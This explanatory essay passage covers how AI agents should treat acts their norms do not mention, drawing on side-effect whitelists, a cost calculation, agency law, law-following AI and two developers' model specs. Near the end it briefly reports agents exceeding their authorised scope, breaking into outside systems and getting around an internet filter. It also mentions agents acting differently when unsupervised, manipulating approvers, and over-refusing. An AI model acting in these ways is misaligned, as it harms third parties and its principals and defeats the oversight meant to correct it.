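Turner tested the method in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, in which agents earned a reward for reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke over 80 vases. The agent with the whitelist finished every level without a side effect when its sensors had a reasonable amount of noise. But the designer of a grid world knows every kind of object in it, so the test could not show how well the method works with kinds of objects that nobody anticipated.

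According to Turner, an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour. One of his examples contradicts this. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the agent is not penalised because the drive still counts as a drive. The whitelist therefore prohibits unlisted changes by default if the agent's categories can describe them, but permits any change they can't describe.

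An agent restricted to a whitelist would avoid beneficial changes that nobody had thought to approve. Turner warns that this could leave people stuck in a tolerable but inferior future. He suggests letting the agent propose additions to the list. It should be indifferent to whether a person accepts them, since otherwise it would have a reason to manipulate that person.

Turner also admits that his agents are "clingy", meaning they try to stop other people from causing unapproved changes. If the vase's owner decides to smash it, the agent has an incentive to interfere. A default for acts avoids this because it covers only what the agent does. Von Wright's weaker form of prohibitive closure always left the agent free to refrain, but under a penalty on effects, the agent can be penalized for refraining.

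The question underlying these difficulties is which changes matter. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna said that a measure of side effects probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. Almost any act slightly alters next year's weather, which nobody minds, but people would mind if an agent deliberately steered a hurricane into a city. Choosing a default doesn't settle which of these changes should count, so the designer still has to decide what people care about.

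### Acting, refraining or asking

An agent facing an unmentioned act can also ask someone. A simple calculation with four quantities shows when this is worthwhile:

- **p** is the chance that whoever wrote the norms would have forbidden the act.
- **H** is the harm if the agent does an act they would have forbidden.
- **B** is the benefit lost if the agent refrains from an act they would have allowed.
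- **c** is the cost of asking, including the delay.

If the person the agent asks always answers correctly, the expected cost is pH for acting, (1 − p)B for refraining and c for asking. The table shows these costs for the delivery robot, using invented figures in euros.

| Unmentioned act | p | H | B | c | Cost of acting | Cost of refraining | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a passer-by to hold a door | 1% | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.02 | 4.95 | Act |
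| Photograph the doorstep | 20% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.80 | Refrain |
| Leave a parcel with a neighbour | 30% | 40 | 5 | 1 | 12.00 | 3.50 | Ask |
| The same, when the customer is hard to reach | 30% | 40 | 5 | 10 | 12.00 | 3.50 | Refrain |

Over the first three rows, always acting (permissive closure) costs €14.02, always refraining (prohibitive closure) costs €9.25, always asking costs €3.00, and choosing the cheapest option in each row costs €1.82.

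Acting has a lower expected loss than refraining when p is below B / (B + H), which is about 11% for the neighbour. Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between c / H and 1 − c / B. For the neighbour, that range is 2.5% to 80% when the customer is easy to reach, so the robot can decide to ask without a precise estimate of p. For the photograph, asking never has the lowest expected loss, because the loss from asking is as large as the photograph's value.

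The calculation is least reliable when the stakes are highest. Suppose an act would save €5 but could do €100,000 of harm. Acting is then better than refraining only if the chance of harm is below 0.005%, and nobody can tell a 0.005% chance from a 0.05% chance for an act that has never happened before. When the harm could be serious and irreversible, a fixed rule to ask or refrain is safer than relying on an estimate.

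The agent's own search also distorts p, because the agent doesn't choose at random. Suppose the owner would have forbidden 20 of 1,000 possible routes, and a checking program catches 18 of them. Two bad routes remain among 982, so a route picked at random would be bad about 0.2% of the time. But if those two are also the fastest, perhaps because they cut through private gardens, an agent that picks the fastest route will choose a bad one every time.

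People who are asked too many questions stop reading them. If the customer approves half of the requests she would have refused on reflection, asking about the neighbour costs €1 plus half of €12, or €7, and refraining becomes the better choice. An agent that asks about passers-by and doors makes its later questions about parcels less useful.

Adding up harms and benefits also hides who gains and who loses. The company gains when the robot saves time, but the customer loses if the neighbour keeps her parcel. The sum also makes sense only when it is unclear whether an act is permitted. If the law or the owner has clearly forbidden an act, even a large benefit does not make it permitted.

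### What the law allows and what the principal granted

The calculation assumes that all the norms have one author. In practice, whether the law allows an unmentioned act is a separate question from whether the person the agent works for has authorised it.

Agency law deals with the second question for human representatives, whom it calls agents. The person an agent represents is the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent has a duty to act only within the scope of its actual authority. The law lets anyone sell their own house, but an employee sent to sell his boss's van may not sell the boss's house as well.

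An agent's authority can be express or implied. It extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a chapter of a free law textbook, gives the example of a driver hired to take a package across the country, who may buy petrol at the principal's expense although nobody mentioned it. In another example, Adam is buying books for Paul from a man who bullied Paul at school, and the contract includes a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to private arbitration. Adam may sign a purchase agreement but has no authority to accept that clause, because it is unrelated to buying books.

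Harder cases depend on the circumstances. In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), an agent picks the most expensive courier service because the principal gave no direction and the matter was urgent. The paper concludes that the agent probably had implied authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares actual authority to a specification in computer science, but notes that in agency law the specification is expected to be incomplete. Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents will have to interpret their instructions and exercise discretion.

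Agency law therefore applies a prohibitive default that is looser than default deny in a policy engine. The engine would refuse the petrol because no permission matches the request. Under agency law, permission depends on the purpose of the task, so an agent whose instructions mention neither is allowed the petrol but not a house.

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book a flight to Oslo for under €300.

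| Act | Lawful for the user? | Within the agent's authority? | May the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket for €280 | Yes | Yes, expressly | Yes |
| Give the airline the user's passport number | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Cancel a dentist's appointment that clashes with the flight | Yes | No | Only after asking |
| Claim a student discount for a user who isn't a student | No | No, even if the user orders it | No |

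The third row shows why lawfulness is not enough. The freedom to cancel the appointment belongs to the user, not to her agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that an authorised delegate exercises the principal's entitlement and needs none of its own. An agent that exceeds its authority therefore has no freedom of its own that would permit the action. The paper's example is an agent that, while working for a user, scrapes training data for the company that made it.

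This also limits the exploration argument. Gaus and Nichols defend people's liberty to try new things, and a user can delegate as much of that liberty to an agent as she likes, for example by telling it to try any supplier and spend up to €500. But the argument gives no reason to let the agent experiment with money she has not offered.

The comparison with human agents is only an analogy. In his textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. A human agent who exceeds his authority may also have to pay for the consequences. Software has no money to pay with, so the threat of liability does not restrain it directly, and the scope condition is therefore more important.

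The user may be bound by what her agent did without authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that this happens when the principal's words or conduct led someone else to reasonably believe that the agent was authorised. In narrow circumstances, the law also recognises an "agency of necessity" that doesn't depend on the principal's consent. In an English case from 1874, a railway company recovered the cost of stabling a horse that nobody had collected from the station. A designer can include a similar exception for emergencies in which the agent can't reach anyone and doing nothing would cause serious harm.

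### Agents that follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order and would not use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. They point out that human agents also have a duty to obey only lawful instructions. Their proposal is aimed at high-stakes settings such as government and covers a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

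O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that existing law imposes duties on human beings, so a program cannot break it. If a designer took permissive closure literally and let an agent do whatever the law does not forbid it to do, the agent could do anything, including breaking into a bank's computers. They propose that the law should impose duties on AI agents directly. Until it does, a designer can ask whether an act would be illegal if a person did it.

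The main criticisms are about how strictly an agent should obey the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, compares automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law being enforced. Legislators may have written some rules without expecting anyone to apply them every time. An agent that strictly obeyed Dutch drug law would refuse to do the accounts of a cannabis coffee shop that prosecutors have decided to tolerate.

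Participants also asked whether a law-following agent should go by the text of a law or by its purpose. The choice affects how many acts permissive closure permits. An agent that reads prohibitions literally finds more acts that no law forbids, including close substitutes for the forbidden ones, than an agent that reads them by purpose. But reading by purpose leaves the agent to settle more borderline cases by its own judgement, and open texture makes those cases hard to settle.

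Another criticism is that an agent can learn unfair shortcuts. If a model has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, it might refuse a man's request but grant the same one from a woman. An agent that estimates p for an unmentioned act could make the same mistake. Developers must also avoid "overrefusal", which makes the agent less useful without making anyone safer.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds legal models for imposing duties on something that is not a full legal person, but doubts that developers can make an agent's legal compliance last. The agent may behave well in tests but differently once supervision weakens.

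None of these objections shows that an agent should be free to break serious laws, and most are weaker if the legal condition covers only those laws, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. The scope condition can be broader because mistakes under it are easier to correct. A user whose agent is too timid can widen its authority in one sentence, but she can't change the law. There is therefore a good case for requiring both conditions, with a permissive default for the legal condition and agency law's purpose-based default for the scope condition. If the user is a public body like Somerset's council, the legal default may be prohibitive as well.

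Many agents have more than one principal, which is a harder problem. Some participants at the Cambridge workshop argued that an agent has a network of relationships, with duties that can conflict. A shopping agent, for example, answers to the company that built it, the shop that runs it and the customer who uses it. Until somebody ranks these principals, nobody can tell whether "the principal" has authorised an act.

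### How two developers treat silence

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both documents rank the principals. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a specific category that requires refusal or a safer answer. The default for instructions is therefore permissive, and the model should help with any request that no category covers.

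OpenAI is more cautious about steps that nobody requested. Its ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors include controlling side effects and staying within bounds. For long tasks, it wants the model and the user to agree on a scope in advance, including which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when to seek approval. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that instructions will still have gaps, and it expects an agent to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

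Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. When a company's instructions do not address a situation, Claude should lean towards helping, within the spirit of those instructions. The constitution also bars Claude from taking high-stakes actions on its own initiative if its principals have prohibited them or would prohibit them if asked. The "would prohibit" condition covers actions the principals have not addressed, so it in effect requires Claude to estimate p.

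An agreed scope is easier to check afterwards, because an investigator can compare what the agent did with what the user approved. But a scope is another list, so it will leave out some acts that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's test covers those acts too, but it relies on a prediction that the model makes while trying to finish a task, and that prediction may be wrong.

The two companies largely agree about acts that are hard to undo. OpenAI wants its models to prefer approaches with fewer irreversible side effects and to check with the user when the stakes justify it. Anthropic notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and suggests that Claude make its choices reversible and continue with other work. It considers a pause most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Both approaches fit the calculation above, in which a large H justifies asking a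 question that would be a nuisance when H is small.

### Missing norms and broken ones

In 2026 both companies reported that agents had gone beyond their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into the systems of outside organisations during tests. Entering someone else's computer without permission is a crime for people in most countries, so an agent that met the legal condition would have refused to do it under a permissive default as well as a prohibitive one.

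Such incidents can have quite different causes. Suppose a company tells an agent to free some disk space, and it deletes the only backups. The log records the same deletion in each of these cases:

| Instruction about backups | What went wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent treated silence as permission | A new prohibition or a stricter default |
| "Don't delete backups" | The agent did not recognise the folder `old_snapshots` as backups | Clearer terms or a list of protected folders |
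| "Don't delete backups" | The agent recognised the backups and deleted them anyway | Better training, monitoring and less access |

Only the first row is about the default. In the second row, the norm exists but the agent fails to apply it. Something similar can happen when people misconfigure a test, so that an agent permitted to attack a practice target can reach a real one. In the third row, adding norms is useless because the agent has already ignored one.

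Taking away the agent's access to the backups would prevent the deletion in all three cases, since regimentation does not depend on the agent's cooperation. But technical barriers can have gaps too. In one of the incidents that OpenAI reported, an agent got around a filter on its internet access.

A developer can often tell which kind of failure occurred by repeating the task in a safe copy of the system, with and without an explicit prohibition. Suppose the agent deletes the backups in `old_snapshots` in 40 of 100 runs when its instructions don't mention them. If adding "don't delete anything in `old_snapshots`" reduces this to one run, the original instructions were missing a norm or stated it too vaguely. If the agent still deletes them in 38 runs, rewriting the default will not solve the problem.
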